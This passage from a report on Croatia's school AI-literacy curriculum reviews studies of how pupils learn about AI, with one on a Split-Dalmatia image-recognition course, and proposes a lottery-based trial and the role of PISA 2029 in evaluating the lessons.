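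These courses are also much shorter than Croatia's. Kong, Yang and Chow's *Teaching Machine Learning to Senior Primary Students* evaluated a machine learning course with 145 sixth-graders in Hong Kong, and even that course took only six hours. Croatian pupils have far more time to practise, but their results may vary more from class to class because their teachers do not follow a fixed course.

### Confidence is a poor measure

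Researchers can ask pupils how much they have learned, or they can set them a task. Puppart and Aru did both:

- **Self-rating:** after reading the text, pupils rated on a four-point scale whether they were better informed about how ChatGPT works.
- **Test of performance:** pupils saw a mathematics puzzle with ChatGPT's answer and had to decide whether to use it.

Pupils in Estonia who read the longer text rated themselves better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, with effect sizes of 0.70 and 0.76, but they made no better decisions on the puzzles. The self-ratings alone would have made the text look more effective than it was.

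Clerc and colleagues found the same problem in another way. They asked pupils about their attitudes to ChatGPT, including whether they knew its limits, and compared the ratings with their scores on the science problems. The correlation was 0.01, so the ratings did not predict the scores. The researchers had adapted the questionnaire from one for university students and nobody had validated it for this age group, so a better questionnaire might be somewhat more predictive.

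A good lesson can lower a pupil's confidence. Before the lesson, she may think she can check a chatbot's answer by asking it "Are you sure?" Afterwards, she knows that she needs an independent source and may rate herself as less able, although she has improved.

Self-ratings remain common because they are quick to collect. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) measured the effect of one-off workshops mainly through pupils' own reports of their knowledge and confidence. The survey had 205 responses before the workshops and 163 afterwards. If the least interested pupils skipped the second survey, the average could have risen even if no pupil had learned anything.

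Short knowledge tests can also be given on a large scale. *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026) tested more than 1.8 million vocational students with ten right-or-wrong questions. The test's reliability was 0.63, where 1 is perfect, which is too low for grading individual students but adequate for comparing large groups.

In *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that true-or-false and open questions measured pupils' prompting skills better than multiple-choice questions. Open questions take longer to mark, but the researchers' automatic grader marked pupils' prompts satisfactorily.

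### The Split-Dalmatia study

Croatia has some research of its own on AI lessons, from a course separate from CARNET's. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in K-12* (Lišnić, Zaharija and Mladenović, 2025) reports on three years of an extracurricular activity at 12 schools in Split-Dalmatia County, where pupils in the upper grades of primary school completed 112 projects. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could motivate pupils to learn programming, and whether it would fit into the existing informatics curriculum without extra hours.

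University teachers in Split designed the course, which had 35 hours a year and no grades. Each pupil made a web application that recognised objects in pictures. Most could not have programmed one from scratch, so they started from a template and used ml5.js, a free collection of ready-made code that handles the machine learning. They added their own code and training pictures. The pupils' teachers had four workshops, video lessons, worked tasks, an online chat group and monthly meetings. This was more structured help than the single training session that CARNET requires.

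The researchers examined the projects, interviewed some of the pupils and collected teachers' notes. The projects commonly used variables, conditions and loops, the basic building blocks of a program. Most of the pupils interviewed were proud of their work, and almost all wanted to join a similar activity the following year. The teacher made a clear difference, even though everyone had the same materials. Projects were weaker where teachers had skipped some programming concepts, and pupils worked harder for a teacher they already knew.

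The pupils learned some AI literacy. Several programs confused huskies with Alaskan malamutes, mostly because the training pictures of both breeds had snow in the background. Pupils who collected pictures with more varied backgrounds and lighting got noticeably better results. But many of those interviewed could not explain what a neural network is, or said only that it works like the human brain. Marx and colleagues found something similar in Germany, where pupils understood the data better than the model.

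Still, the study is mainly about motivation to program. Most of the criteria for judging the projects concerned the code, such as whether it worked, how clear it was and which programming concepts it used, though data quality was also a criterion. The course's final project did not require pupils to check a chatbot's claim or decide when not to use AI, which are central aims of CARNET's curriculum.

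Even on motivation, the evidence is limited. The pupils had volunteered, and the researchers had no control group learning to program without AI. Counting completed projects also leaves out pupils who gave up. The researchers matched the course to the informatics curriculum but taught it as an additional activity. It may well fit into ordinary lessons, but they did not test this.

The researchers also collected some test results from before and after the course and compared participants with other pupils. They left these results for separate papers, which could be more useful than the interviews for judging what pupils learned.

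### How to test the Croatian curriculum

The main difficulty in evaluating CARNET's lessons is that pupils choose them. Those who sign up probably know more about AI already, and they may learn more about it at home during the year. In an invented example, an evaluator gives a 20-point test to pupils who take the elective and to others in the same year:

| | September | June | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
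| Pupils in the elective | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Other pupils | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Pupils in the elective gained three points, but the other pupils gained two without the course, so a better estimate of its effect is one point. Testing only the elective pupils, or comparing the two groups only in June, would give an estimate of three points. Even one point may be too high, because pupils who are keen on AI might have improved faster anyway.

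A lottery solves this problem. If 24 pupils apply for 12 places, the school can draw names and offer the others a place the following year. Both groups then consist of pupils who wanted the course. The evaluator should compare everyone who won a place with everyone who did not, including winners who later dropped out. Excluding the dropouts would make the course look more effective than it is, because the least interested pupils are the most likely to leave.

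Few schools may have enough applicants for a lottery, so drawing lots among schools would be more practical. *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a Czech and Slovak trial that draws lots to decide which schools get an AI learning tool early and which wait.

CARNET could recruit schools in the spring of 2027 and have each school sign up interested pupils before a draw decides when it starts. Half of the schools would start that autumn, and the other half would start a year later. CARNET cannot stop a school from using the curriculum in the meantime, because it is a public document, but it could offer training and materials to schools that agree to wait.

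Such a trial would not need to be very large. An evaluator would need roughly 175 pupils on each side, drawn individually, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, about the size of the French gain in final scores. Drawing whole schools requires more pupils, because those in the same group tend to have similar scores. With 15 pupils per group and a tenth of the variation in scores between groups, each side would need about 420 pupils, or 28 groups. A good test in September could halve that number, because much of the variation in June scores reflects what pupils already knew. CARNET would have to recruit schools that had not yet started the course.

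The test would have to be fair to classes that covered different learning outcomes. It could focus on topics that nearly every teacher should reach, such as data quality and checking generated content. Pupils could explain why a classifier trained on snowy pictures fails in summer. They could also use the internet to decide which of six chatbot answers to trust, when three are wrong. Markers should not know who took the course, and teachers should record which outcomes they taught.

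Pupils should take a second version of the test in September 2028, after the summer holidays and just before the waiting schools begin. This would show how much they still remembered after about three months and leave nearly a year to analyse the results before BrAIn ends.

### BrAIn's plans and PISA 2029

No plan for such an evaluation was known by early December 2026. The timetable in Dobrić's slides lists a "teacher evaluation" for 2025, followed by a curriculum revision. BrAIn's long-term research concerns technology and wellbeing, so it may not measure what pupils learn from the lessons.

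The OECD's next round of PISA, in 2029, will test media and AI literacy directly, as the one additional subject that each round includes besides reading, mathematics and science. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports that more than 90 countries and economies will take part in the round as a whole. *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the new part should cover. According to Media & Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework*, the test will assess whether young people can act critically and responsibly in surroundings shaped by media platforms and AI.

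It is not known whether Croatia will take this part of the test. Joining PISA does not guarantee that it will, because some countries have skipped the additional subject in earlier rounds.

If Croatia takes part in PISA's AI literacy assessment, the results will show how its 15-year-olds compare with those in countries that chose other approaches, such as Estonia and Slovakia. They will show little about CARNET's curriculum, because a course that reaches 2% of pupils would account for only about 120 in a sample of 6,000 Croatian pupils, and PISA would have no earlier scores for them. If the OECD follows the same schedule as for PISA 2025, which has further volumes due in 2027, the results will probably appear in 2030 or 2031, after the BrAIn project has closed.
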